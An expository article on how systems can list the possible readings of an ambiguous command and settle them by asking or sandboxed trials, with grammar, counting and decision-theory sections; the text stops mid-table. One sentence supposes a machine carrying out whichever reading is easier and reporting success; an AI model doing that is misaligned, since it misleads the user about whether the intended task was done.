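# Listing the Possible Readings of an Ambiguous Command and Settling Them by Question or Sandboxed Trial

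## What it means to list the readings of a command

People now give computers many of their instructions in ordinary language, and the computer has to turn each one into something exact, such as a database query, a line of code or a path for a robot arm, before it can act. One English sentence often corresponds to several exact instructions. Philosophers have worried about this ambiguity since Aristotle, mostly because it spoils arguments, but a machine that acts on the wrong meaning can also destroy files. One remedy is for the machine to list every exact meaning the sentence permits and, if there is more than one, find out which the person meant before doing anything irreversible.

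Suppose an administrator types "Delete the logs and backups older than 30 days" in a folder that holds 120 logs, 70 of them older than 30 days, and 20 backups, 12 of them older. If the age limit covers both kinds of file, the machine deletes 70 logs and 12 backups, 82 files in all. If the limit covers only the backups, the machine deletes all 120 logs and the 12 old backups, which makes 132. English grammar allows both. As conditions that a file must meet in order to go, they look like this:

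- Reading A: (log OR backup) AND older than 30 days
- Reading B: log OR (backup AND older than 30 days)

The two readings differ only in where the brackets go, but that determines what happens to 50 recent logs. Most people probably hear A first, but an administrator whose logs go to another server every night could reasonably mean B.

A reading is one precise meaning of a command, written in a formal language such as logic, SQL (the standard language for querying databases) or program code. The candidate set is the set of readings a system has produced for one command. A command is ambiguous when its wording permits two or more readings with different requirements.

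Underspecification is a different defect, in which the command leaves out a detail the machine needs. A file's age could be measured from its creation or its last change, and the administrator's sentence leaves this open even though none of its words has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit "one of my sisters"; his meaning is clear, but he hasn't specified which sister. Its more practical example is an order for filet mignon, which doesn't specify cooked or raw, though raw steak is correct at a butcher's and a mistake in a restaurant. When a machine is about to act, a missing detail can do as much damage as a double meaning, and the machine can list the ways to fill it in just as it lists meanings.

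The readings of a vague command can't be listed in this way. In "Delete the old logs", the word "old" has one meaning but no exact cutoff. A log from three years ago is old and yesterday's is not, but some logs in between are borderline. Any cutoff from a week to a year would be a possible reading, so the list has no natural end and the user has to supply a number.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

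Four sources account for most of the trouble in short commands.

| Source | Command | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | "Close port 22" | Shut off socket number 22 on the network switch | Block network traffic addressed to port number 22 |
| Attachment | "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" | Take the pyramid that is on the block and put it in the box | Put the pyramid onto the block that is in the box |
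| Quantifier scope | "Assign a reviewer to every document" | One reviewer takes all the documents | Each document gets a reviewer, perhaps a different one |
| Reference | "Copy the report into the archive and lock it" | Lock the report | Lock the archive |

The log command is a case of attachment ambiguity, because "older than 30 days" could attach to more than one noun. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, used templates to build a dataset of sentences like these and paired each with two logical formulas. One of their templates has much the same bracket problem. When a man "drank and ate or swam", the sentence can be read as "(drank and ate) or swam" or as "drank and (ate or swam)".

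The difference in scope is hard to hear but easier to see in a formula, where *r* is a reviewer and *d* is a document. The first reading, ∃r ∀d assigned(r, d), means that some reviewer has every document. The second, ∀d ∃r assigned(r, d), means that every document has some reviewer. Whatever satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so a machine that gives all the documents to one reviewer has obeyed the command on either reading, though it may have annoyed a person who expected the work to be shared.

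Grammar also permits readings that nobody intends. The Stanford entry's example is "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could in principle mean that the same person is in an accident every 10 seconds. A complete list includes many such readings, and the number of readings can grow fast as sentences get longer.

### The procedure

The machine lists the possible readings of a command and merges those that are equivalent. If more than one remains, it treats this as a warning and asks a question or runs a sandboxed trial to settle which one is meant.

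A grammar can produce the readings, but more recently researchers have asked a language model to do it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) prompts a model for up to five interpretations of a question, each a "self-contained, precise reformulation" that should lead to a meaningfully different answer. Those reformulations can themselves be ambiguous because they are in English, which is the reason for insisting on a formal language.

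A system can list the possible readings of a command without asking which one was meant. *Masked IRL* (2025), a robotics paper, considers the command "Stay away", which doesn't say what to stay away from. The researchers gave the language model GPT-5 a record of a person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to infer clarified commands that would explain the difference. If the demonstration avoided many objects, GPT-5 was meant to return all the possible clarifications. The researchers then used the whole list as extra training data for the robot. Keeping every reading is sensible for training, but it doesn't help a machine that has to decide now whether to delete a log.

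Merging matters because the same reading can come out in several forms. For example, "(log AND old) OR (backup AND old)" is reading A with the brackets multiplied out. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues standardized every formula by turning it into a tree, sorting the branches alphabetically and replacing the variable names, so that formulas which differ only in order or variable names become identical. Sorting alone would not catch the multiplied-out version of A, which takes a step of algebra to match. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs, or two formulas of first-order logic, are equivalent, so some duplicates will survive, and each may raise a false alarm.

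Two readings are equivalent only if they require the same behaviour in every situation, not just in today's folder. If all 120 logs were old, A and B would both delete 132 files. They would still be different readings, because they could delete different files if the command were run again next month.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) defines 𝒜(q) as the set of valid solutions consistent with a query *q*, and counts the query as ambiguous when |𝒜(q)| > 1. This definition covers missing details as well as double meanings. The paper then adds a set of preferences *P*, which narrows the query to a single solution and contains only the specifications that the user cares about. Any reasonable assumption will do for everything else. A second valid solution is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not always justify interrupting the user. For example, an administrator may not care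 whether age is measured from creation or last change.

The procedure depends on a complete list of readings, so finding only one reading is weaker evidence that a command is clear than it seems. If the system listed only B, it would treat the command as clear and delete 50 recent logs without warning.

The machine can settle the ambiguity without showing anyone a formula by asking about a distinguishing scenario, a concrete case that fits one reading but not another. For example, it would delete a log from last week under reading B but keep it under reading A, so it can ask, "Should last week's logs go too?" However, people soon lose patience with a machine that asks about everything.

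In a trial, the machine copies the folder into two sandboxes, which are isolated environments where it can run actions and discard the results. It runs A in one and B in the other. The first copy ends with 58 files and the second with 8, and the difference is the 50 recent logs. The trial shows how the readings differ, but a person or a rule fixed in advance must still decide what happens to those logs.

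### The usual alternatives

Most systems don't list the possible readings of a command, and the most common policy is to act on the most likely one. An early example is DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which Warren Teitelman added to a version of the programming language Lisp in 1968, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*. *Automatic Error Correction*, an earlier manual chapter, explains that when a command failed, DWIM compared the offending word with a list of known words and scored how closely each one matched. Matches scored higher when the words were longer and had fewer disagreements. If one word was closest, and close enough, DWIM used it and continued. For example, it would probably change VONS to CONS. CONZ is equally close to CONS and COND, so DWIM made no correction, which is a simple case of the rule for more than one surviving reading.

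The user could choose between a TRUSTING mode, in which DWIM made most corrections without asking, and a CAUTIOUS mode, in which it asked for approval first. Even in CAUTIOUS mode, DWIM usually went ahead if the user didn't answer within a set time. According to the chapter, a wrong guess did no harm, because the user would have had to step in anyway and could undo the change. A footnote gives one exception, a correction that started a destructive computation, but reports that this had not yet happened.

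The entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and stories, tells of a user at the research centre Xerox PARC who typed "delete *$" to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were no such files, so DWIM displayed a message that it was treating the command as "delete *" and began to delete everything on the disk. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. The story may have been embellished, but it is plausible that DWIM reported its interpretation and acted on it without waiting for an answer.

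Another limit, which matters more for ordinary language, is that DWIM started work only when a command failed. "Delete the logs and backups older than 30 days" would run without error under either reading, so it would not have triggered DWIM.

The policy of acting on the likeliest reading has worked well enough to last. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column by a former user of a machine with DWIM, recalls that the feature succeeded surprisingly often and treats it as a small version of the problem of getting AI to do what people mean. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to identify "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want, to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity. This is the same policy with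 an exception, but the model must still judge which ambiguities are genuine. Listing a candidate set of readings is one way to make that judgement less dependent on intuition.

A second alternative is to forbid ambiguity by restricting the language. Attempto Controlled English, or ACE, looks like English, but fixed rules give every sentence exactly one meaning. Under Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* (2013), a relative clause modifies the noun immediately before it, a prepositional phrase modifies the verb, and quantifiers take scope in the order they appear. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* describes 100 restricted languages based on English, from 1930 onwards.

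The rules give the machine a single reading, but a sentence can still be ambiguous to a person who has forgotten them. Under ACE's rule, the age limit in "logs and backups that are older than 30 days" applies only to the backups, which is reading B, the more destructive one. Someone who means reading A has to repeat the clause after "logs", and the sentence contains no reminder to do so.

The last alternative is to take the strictest reading, the one that permits the least. This works rather well for the log command. All 82 files removed under reading A are also removed under reading B, so a machine that follows A at worst leaves 50 logs behind, and a second command can remove them.

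If the command is instead "Keep the logs and backups older than 30 days and delete the rest", A deletes 58 files and B deletes only 8, so B is now the cautious choice. The machine therefore has to measure strictness by a reading's effects, not by the sentence's structure. With "Close port 22", neither reading contains the other, so "strictest" has no obvious meaning.

### From SHRDLU to a safety problem

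Asking the user which meaning they intended is nearly as old as DWIM. Terry Winograd's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program*, described SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about a simulated table of toy blocks and moved them on command. SHRDLU turned each sentence into a small program and ran it, so its readings were executable code.

*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample session in which the user asks SHRDLU how many things are on top of green cubes. SHRDLU's rules of thumb produced no clear decision about the meaning of "on top of", so it said it was unsure and offered two numbered choices, directly on the surface or anywhere above. Winograd had written the two paraphrases in advance and stored them with the dictionary entry for "on".

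SHRDLU had other methods besides asking questions. When "it" could refer to two things, SHRDLU could state its assumption and carry on. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it declined. It settled the command about the blue pyramid and the block, in the table above, silently. It first looked for a "blue pyramid on the block", found none in the scene, and went back for the other parse. This is efficient, but it doesn't list the possible readings. If there had been a blue pyramid on a block, SHRDLU would apparently have accepted the first parse and might never have reached the second.

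In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The first of its eight topics was a related problem they called "inductive ambiguity identification". They wanted systems that notice when their training data leave the right answer badly under-determined, and that query the user "only when necessary".

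Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about an army's neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones suspiciously well. Researchers then found that all the Soviet photographs were taken on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and ask about such cases.

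The ambiguity here lies in the examples rather than in anyone's wording, but the same logic applies. The agenda points to a framework called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), in which a learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a person supplies the answer. The goal is to find algorithms that output ⊥ only a limited number of times. If the hypotheses are readings of a command, the machine can handle the folder file by file. It deletes a 45-day-old log because both readings call for that, and asks about a 3-day-old log because they disagree. It could remove 82 files at once and hold back only the 50 on which the readings differ.

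Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets, and that the useful guarantees held only if one of the hypotheses in the set was correct. For commands, the second condition means that the list must include the reading the person intended.

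## How a grammar produces every reading, and how many there are

A grammar has one clear advantage over a language model as a source of readings. Its rules for combining words are explicit, so a program can find every analysis they allow. The drawback is that the list of analyses is long.

### From a command to its formulas

In *Using model-theoretic semantic interpretation to guide statistical parsing and word recognition*, Schuler uses the command "Hold a glass under the faucet" to explain the rules of a spoken-language interface. A thirsty person who says this wants any glass held under the faucet. A person clearing the sink may want someone to hold the glass already under the faucet. A small grammar in the style of Schuler's produces both the filling reading and the clearing reading. Each of its rules pairs a way of joining phrases with a way of joining their meanings.

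| Phrase | Parts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | "a glass" | *x* is a glass |
| Prepositional phrase | "under the faucet" | *x* is under the faucet |
| Noun phrase | noun phrase + prepositional phrase | Add the condition to the description of *x* |
| Verb phrase | "hold" + noun phrase | Choose an *x* that fits the description and hold it |
| Verb phrase | verb phrase + prepositional phrase | Add the condition to the result of the action |

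The program that applies the rules, a parser, keeps its results in a chart, which is a table with one cell for every stretch of the sentence. It starts with short stretches, entering "a glass" as a noun phrase and "under the faucet" as a prepositional phrase. Then it joins neighbouring stretches, entering "hold a glass" as a verb phrase and "a glass under the faucet" as a noun phrase. Finally, it tries every way of dividing the whole sentence in two, and two divisions work: "hold" with "a glass under the faucet", and "hold a glass" with "under the faucet". The cell for the whole sentence therefore has a single label, verb phrase, and two records of how to build it.

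To get a formula, the parser follows one record down to the words and applies the meaning half of each rule on the way back up:

- Filling: choose *x* where glass(*x*); bring about hold(*x*) ∧ under(*x*, faucet)
- Clearing: choose *x* where glass(*x*) ∧ under(*x*, faucet); bring about hold(*x*)

If the only glass is on a shelf, a robot can obey the filling reading but not the clearing one.

The meaning rules need as much care as the grammar. Schuler's own rules join all the conditions with "and", so both analyses would produce the formula hold(*x*) ∧ glass(*x*) ∧ under(*x*, faucet). A program that merged identical formulas would be left with one reading and treat the command as clear, although the grammar had produced two analyses.

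The chart saves work because the parser analyses "under the faucet" once and uses the result in both readings. The saving is large in longer sentences. Schuler, in *Computational properties of environment-based disambiguation*, parsed 15 instructions from an aircraft manufacturer. Sharing parts between analyses reduced the number of nodes, the points at which phrases join, from 5,366 to 557. The time needed to fill a chart grows with the cube of the sentence's length, even where the number of analyses grows exponentially. But a program that shows or runs each reading still has to take them out of the chart one at a time.

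### Counting them

In 1982 Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, showed that prepositional phrases follow a well-known series, the Catalan numbers:

Cat(*n*) = (2*n* choose *n*) − (2*n* choose *n* − 1)

The formula counts the ways to arrange *n* pairs of brackets. Its first term counts every sequence of *n* opening and *n* closing brackets, and its second removes those in which a bracket closes before it opens. For three pairs, this gives 20 − 15 = 5.

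A verb, an object and *n* prepositional phrases have Cat(*n* + 1) analyses, so one to four phrases give 2, 5, 14 and 42. "Move the files in the folder on the server" has two phrases and therefore five analyses. If neither phrase is part of the object, there are two, because "on the server" can go with the verb or with "the folder". If only the first is part of the object, there is one, with "on the server" going with the verb. If both are part of the object, there are two, because "on the server" can describe the files or the folder. Eight phrases give 4,862 analyses.

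The verb "put" needs a destination, which uses up one phrase, so its sentences have as many analyses as the series gives for one fewer phrase. "Put the block in the box on the table" has two analyses, and adding "in the kitchen" makes five. Church and Patil tested the prediction on their parser with sentences of the form "It was the number of products of products", and it was correct for up to nine phrases. Other ambiguities increase the number of analyses further. If a word can be a noun or a verb, the total is the sum of the counts for the two cases. If the subject and predicate each have five analyses, the sentence has 25.

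These patterns occur in real text. In *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, Merlo, Crocker and Berthouzoz counted them in the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-parsed text. They found 4,683 cases of a verb and an object with two prepositional phrases, and all five possible structures were common, with between 535 and 1,394 examples each. All 14 structures for three phrases also occurred, the rarest of them 15 times in 907 cases. A program that always chose the most common structure would be wrong about 70% of the time with two phrases and 81% with three. People use all of these patterns, so a designer can't shorten the list by banning the odd-looking ones.

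Quantifiers, words such as "every", "a" and "most", multiply the readings again. A sentence with *n* of them has *n*! possible orderings, which is 6 for three quantifiers and 120 for five. Many of these orderings are equivalent. "Copy every file to every server" has two:

- ∀*f* ∀*s* copied(*f*, *s*)
- ∀*s* ∀*f* copied(*f*, *s*)

Either way every file ends up on every server. "Copy every file to a server" also has two:

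- ∀*f* ∃*s* copied(*f*, *s*)
- ∃*s* ∀*f* copied(*f*, *s*)

The order of the quantifiers matters here. Sending half the files to one server and half to another satisfies the ∀∃ formula but not the ∃∀ formula, which requires one server to hold every file.

Some orderings of quantifiers don't correspond to any reading. Hobbs and Shieber's *An Algorithm for Generating Quantifier Scopings* (1987) gives the example "Every representative of a company saw most samples". Its three quantifiers can be ordered in six ways, but the sentence has only five readings. The excluded ordering places "most samples" between "every representative" and "a company". The company would then have to vary from sample to sample, even though it helps determine who counts as a representative. Hobbs and Shieber's algorithm never builds such formulas, and for one sentence with five quantifiers it produces 42 readings instead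 of 120.

Even with such savings, the number of readings remains very large. Bunt (2008), in *Semantic Underspecification*, repeats a 1999 estimate by Bunt and Muskens that an average sentence of written Dutch, about 12 words long, has some two million readings from word senses and quantifier order alone.

### Poesio's puzzle and Bunt's objection

A sentence can have hundreds of possible readings and still be easy to understand. Poesio calls this the "Combinatorial Explosion Puzzle" in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*. One of his examples is an instruction to a railway planner about moving an engine, loading oranges and moving on, which probably has hundreds of grammatical analyses. Another is a remark about which voters politicians can fool, on which issues and how often. It would have hundreds of thousands of readings if every ordering of its parts counted. Listeners understand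 both without effort, so they can't be generating every reading and choosing one.

People don't generate just one reading either. Poesio quotes a joke, similar to the car-accident sentence, in which a reporter announces that a man is mugged in New York every 11 seconds and then promises to interview him. Listeners have to hold two readings at once to find it funny. Poesio also cites experiments in which people seem to consider several senses of a word, or several structures, and drop most of them as they take in the context.

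Poesio therefore separates semantic ambiguity, which is a property of the grammar and affects nearly every sentence, from perceived ambiguity, which arises when a listener in a particular situation ends up with more than one interpretation. A computer needs to detect the second kind. If a user types "move the engine to Avon" after discussing two engines, Poesio wants the system to notice the ambiguity and ask which engine, but not to ask about the hundreds of analyses that only a linguist would find.

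The puzzle is a weaker argument against listing for machines than for people, because a computer can easily print 4,862 trees. Poesio concedes in a footnote that the size of the search is not the real problem. The hard part is choosing among the interpretations, most of which he considers plausible. Hobbs and Shieber point out that a complete list, even one no user ever sees, is also useful as a benchmark for testing quicker methods, since without it nobody can tell which readings they have missed.

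Bunt's objection is more basic, because he doubts that the list of readings has an end. If someone is painting a house in a light and a dark green, the instruction to paint a window frame green is ambiguous between the two. In a paint shop, "green" has to be more precise still, and nothing in the language limits how precise it can get. Noun pairs raise the same problem. An Apple computer, an Apple employee and the Apple logo are each related to the company in a different way, and Bunt sees no limit to the relations that a speaker could intend. He concludes that a sentence in general doesn't have a finite number of interpretations, so a program can't construct them all, however fast it is.

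His own reply is to choose a level of detail, build representations down to that level, and leave anything finer to be inferred when context requires it. For a machine that acts, its equipment often suggests the level. A painting robot with four tins of green paint has four ways to obey, however many shades of green exist. This makes the list of readings finite, but whether it is complete then depends on the level the designer chose. If the robot's software records all four tins as "green", it will find one reading and start painting.

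### Keeping the readings in one structure

Most linguists who faced these numbers decided not to write the readings out. They use an underspecified representation, a single structure that stands for many formulas. Bunt describes it as a set of fragments together with constraints on how they may fit. For "Copy every file to a server", the fragments could be these, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are holes that other fragments can fill:

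- L1: ∀*f* (file(*f*) → *h*₁)
- L2: ∃*s* (server(*s*) ∧ *h*₂)
- L3: copied(*f*, *s*)

The only constraint is that L3 must end up inside both L1 and L2. If L2 goes into *h*₁ and L3 into *h*₂, each file may go to a different server. If L1 goes into *h*₂ and L3 into *h*₁, every file goes to the same server. A command with ten quantifiers needs about eleven fragments, whereas writing out every ordering could take more than three million formulas. *Localizing Expression Of Ambiguity* (Bear and Hobbs, 1987) describes a program that does something similar for prepositional phrases and relative clauses, keeping each uncertain attachment as a local choice within one logical form.

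Poesio assumes that people also leave parts of a meaning open until they need them. Radó and Bott, in *Underspecified representations of scope ambiguity*, report some evidence that people work out a sentence's meaning only as far as necessary, but they don't settle whether the mind holds anything like these structures.

A machine can ask about a hole directly. Asking "Should all the files go to the same server?" settles the command above without anyone writing out either formula. The machine still has to work out whether the choice matters, because every way of filling the holes may give the same meaning. Koller and Thater's *An Improved Redundancy Elimination Algorithm for Underspecified Representations* presents an algorithm that removes equivalent readings from the structure without unpacking it. On their test collection, it reduced ambiguity significantly and took almost no time. Hobbs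 and Shieber note that such redundancies become rare with quantifiers such as "most", so the reduction depends on what people say.

Bunt cites a 2005 result by Ebert that none of the main compact formalisms for quantifier order can represent every set of readings exactly. This could matter when the user's answer to a question rules out one reading and the machine must record exactly those that remain.

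Treating a structure that stands for both P and Q as if it meant "P or Q" is a mistake that Poesio calls the disjunction fallacy. The speaker meant one or the other, not "P or Q". If ambiguous sentences did mean "P or Q", the answer to "Does the butcher have kidneys?" would always be yes. A machine that made this mistake with a command could carry out whichever reading was easier and report success.

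Controlled languages avoid this machinery. Under Attempto's rules, the scope of a quantifier such as "for every" or "there is a" extends to the end of the sentence, so word order determines which quantifier takes scope over which. Instead of *n*! possible scope orderings for *n* quantifiers, there is only one.

### Filtering by what exists and what is possible

Another way to shorten the list is to check the readings against the world. SHRDLU did this one analysis at a time, going back for another parse when it found no blue pyramid on a block. Schuler's maintenance system checks all the analyses together. It controls simulated mechanics who repair a jet engine, and a computer model of part of the aircraft lists several hundred objects.

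In the phrase "button on handle beside adapter", either the button or the handle could be beside the adapter. As the parser fills the chart, it stores with each phrase the set of objects it could refer to. It finds the things beside an adapter once and uses that set in both analyses. In Schuler's example, no handle is next to an adapter, so the set for "handle beside adapter" is empty and the parser ranks that analysis lower. One button on a handle is next to an adapter, so the parser keeps the other analysis. Each step combines lists in time proportional to their length, so the total time grows with the number of objects and events times the cube of the sentence's length, not with the number of analyses.

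The method also handles events. If coolant "drained after test at 3:00" and no test took place at 3:00, then 3:00 must be when the coolant drained. The method works less well for quantifier order. It can handle "every" and "each", but for most other quantifiers the system may have to consider every subset of the objects, and the number of subsets doubles with each object added.

Other systems narrow the readings to what the machine can do. *Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016) describes Rosie, a robot arm that moves foam blocks on a table and learns new words and tasks from an instructor. Rosie generates a set of interpretations of a command and keeps only those that match a task it can carry out at that moment. If one task is left, Rosie does it. If several are left, it needs more reasoning or a question to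 decide, and if none is left, it asks the instructor to teach it the task. In "Open it", "it" could refer to any object in view, but only the stove and the pantry can be opened, so at most two interpretations remain.

When two candidates remain, Rosie ranks them by how recently the conversation or the robot's own actions involved them, and it asks only if the ranking leaves a tie. For "a red cylinder", where any will do, it picks one at random. Mohan and colleagues tested this on 25 instructor utterances, adding extra objects to the table to make the references harder. The version that used only camera data asked the most questions, and adding knowledge of feasible tasks reduced the number. Versions that also tracked attention asked fewer still, and the number didn't rise as objects were added. Every version eventually found the right object, but the test was small and its designers wrote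 the instructions.

Ventura, Diegues and Martins de Matos (2012), in *Frame Interpretation and Validation in a Open Domain Dialogue System*, follow a similar rule. Their system looks up the words of "find the blue ball" in WordNet, a large database of word senses, which has 8 senses for "blue" and 12 for "ball". Only one of the 96 combinations is left, because the robot's memory contains only the colour sense and the physical-object sense. The system then checks which of its plans fit. A plan for finding people fails because a ball is not a person, and the search plan goes ahead. With "start motor nine", two plans fit, because the robot has an internal motor and can also control external ones. The system can then ask the user or choose a plan itself.

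### When the filter removes the right reading

The number of readings left after a filter can be misleading, as Schuler's results for the 15 maintenance instructions show. In two cases the grammar never produced the correct analysis. The filter cut 36 wrong analyses to three, which looks like ordinary ambiguity, but a question to the user would have offered only wrong answers. In another case the filter removed all 32 analyses, including the correct one. That failure is easy to detect because no analyses are left.

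For the remaining 12 instructions, the filter kept the correct analysis and cut the total number of analyses from 207 to 57. It reduced only two instructions to a single analysis and removed no analyses from four. Several rows of figures are identical, so the set probably contains fewer than 15 different sentences.

The worst outcome, in which the only reading left is a wrong one, didn't occur in Schuler's test, but it is easy to construct an example. Ventura and colleagues mention that a system which also shops online might take "a blue ball" to mean a Union musket ball from the American Civil War, and a collector could well mean that. If the robot's memory doesn't include musket balls, the filter removes the collector's reading before the readings are counted, and the robot looks for a toy with no sign that anything is wrong. A filter that prefers readings with something to act on would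 also have made DWIM's choice in the story of the backup files, since only the disastrous reading matched any files.

People are often mistaken about what is in a folder or on a table, and then the reading they intend is the one that refers to nothing. So it is safer to rank readings by whether they match the world than to delete those that don't. The parser in Schuler's spoken-language interface learned from 240 directions to animated characters at a lemonade stand how often phrases refer to nothing, and used this alongside other evidence. On 100 further directions, this raised the share of the correct structure that it recovered from 82% to 85%, and the share of its output that was correct from 78% to 81%. The improvement is modest, but a reading with no referent becomes less likely instead of being deleted. If an action is hard to undo, the machine can also go back to the unfiltered list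 and check whether it discarded a reading only because nothing matched.

Filters also rule out fewer readings as machines become more capable. Rosie can eliminate most readings of "open it" because it can open so little. A program with an administrator's permissions can delete almost anything, and in the log example both the set of 82 files and the set of 132 exist, so neither kind of filter would remove either reading.

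## When it pays to ask, and how many questions are needed

Checking readings against the world rules out neither reading of the log command, so the machine must either act on one or ask the administrator. Asking takes a little of the administrator's time, but a wrong guess may destroy files. Decision theory has a rule for weighing the two.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a mistake

Suppose the machine uses past commands to assign a probability of 0.15 to reading A and 0.85 to reading B. If it acts on B and the administrator meant A, 50 recent logs are gone, which we count as a loss of 100. If it acts on A and the administrator meant B, the 50 logs are still there and a second command removes them, which we count as a loss of 1. We count a question as a loss of 0.5, since it is half as much bother as that second command.

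| Choice | Loss if A was meant (0.15) | Loss if B was meant (0.85) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on B | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Act on A | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column is the sum of each loss times its probability. In general, if reading *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and acting on reading *a* loses *L*(*a*, *i*) when the user meant *i*, the expected loss of acting on *a* is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *L*(*a*, *i*). If the answer reveals the right reading, and acting on the right reading loses nothing, the machine should ask whenever the loss from asking is less than the smallest of these sums.

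Here the smallest sum is 0.85, so asking is better if a question adds a loss of 0.5. If the administrator is asleep and a question adds a loss of 2, the machine should act on A and leave the 50 logs alone. B is never the best choice at these losses, even though it is the much more likely reading. It would beat A only if the probability of A fell below 1 in 101.

With the same two readings and the same probabilities, any of the three choices can be best, depending on the loss from a mistake and from a question. If the machine first takes a snapshot of the folder, so that undoing a wrong deletion means a loss of 1 instead of 100, acting on B has an expected loss of only 0.15 and becomes the best choice.

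A fixed confidence threshold has the same weakness. A machine that acts whenever it is at least 80% sure would delete the recent logs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompted language models to rate how incomplete a request was, from 0 to 1, and to ask a clarifying question if the rating reached a threshold. Half the test tasks were deliberately missing a detail. The separate rating worked better than a single confidence score, but the best threshold depended on the model. In a household simulation, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 score, which penalizes both missed ambiguities and needless questions, from 0.72 to 0.88. The same change cut GPT-5.1's score from 0.64 to 0.07.

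*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the decision rule directly. Its agent estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates the possible answers to each question it could ask, and calculates how much better its best action would be afterwards. That improvement is the question's value of information. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it, and acts when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

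One test mixed two guessing games, with a reward of 1 for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best rival method, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the rivals' settings for that penalty. At 0.10, the agent scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best rival. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The rule allows the agent to ask nothing, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities came from the language model, and Dong and colleagues found them less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

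A machine that looks only one question ahead can also make the opposite error and ask too few questions. If learning two facts would change its action but learning either one alone would not, it assigns each question a value of zero and asks neither.

If asking takes no time or effort, the answer can't make a well-reasoned decision worse on average. The machine can still take the action it would have taken without asking, and it will switch only if another action now looks better. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this old result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The result assumes that the machine updates its probabilities correctly and that asking leaves the available actions unchanged. Asking gains nothing if the machine would take the same action whatever the answer.

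Acting can also provide information, because the user may object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, accounts for this by comparing asking now with acting and receiving a correction. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, whereas every other method compared needed more. For the log command, this is another reason to choose A, since it is the only choice the administrator can still correct if it is wrong.

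In practice, the losses are hard to quantify. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by using planning tasks that a mathematical solver can score. An agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator has the missing facts. The solver labels each fact with its regret, a measure of what is at stake in not knowing it, so no human judge has to decide whether a question was worth asking. Few everyday commands have such a solver, but a file system can at least distinguish a deletion from a move.

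### Splitting the list

When a command has many possible readings, the machine must also choose which question to ask. The usual measure of a question's value is expected information gain, the average amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of reading *i*. Entropy is zero when one reading is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely readings.

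For a yes/no question about a distinguishing scenario, the calculation is short. Each reading fixes the answer, so the information gained about the reading equals the uncertainty about the answer. If *q* is the total probability of the readings that imply "yes", the gain is

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *q* = ½. The best yes/no question therefore divides the probability evenly.

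If the 42 analyses of a command with four prepositional phrases give 42 different, equally likely readings, a question that splits them into two groups of 21 gains 1 bit of information, while "Did you mean this one?" gains only 0.16. Repeated halving leaves at most 21, 11, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1, so six questions are always enough. Six is also the fewest that can guarantee a single reading, because five yes/no answers can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32. Eliminating one reading at a time takes up to 41 questions, and about 21 on average.

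If one of the 42 readings has a probability of ½, the ideal first question is "Did you mean this one?" The machine may also be unable to split the readings evenly, because it needs a concrete case that fits about half of them and that the user can understand.

A question with more possible answers can provide more information. A question with seven answers could cut 42 readings to 6, and another with six answers could identify the right one. The machine could even show all 42 and ask the user to pick. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, point out that this gains the most information but makes the user examine every option. They prefer questions with a few possible answers that divide the list evenly.

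Information gain doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be, so it can be a poor guide to when a question matters. In the log example, asking avoids the expected loss of acting on A or of acting on B, whichever is smaller.

| Probability of A | Information gained by asking (bits) | Expected loss avoided by asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
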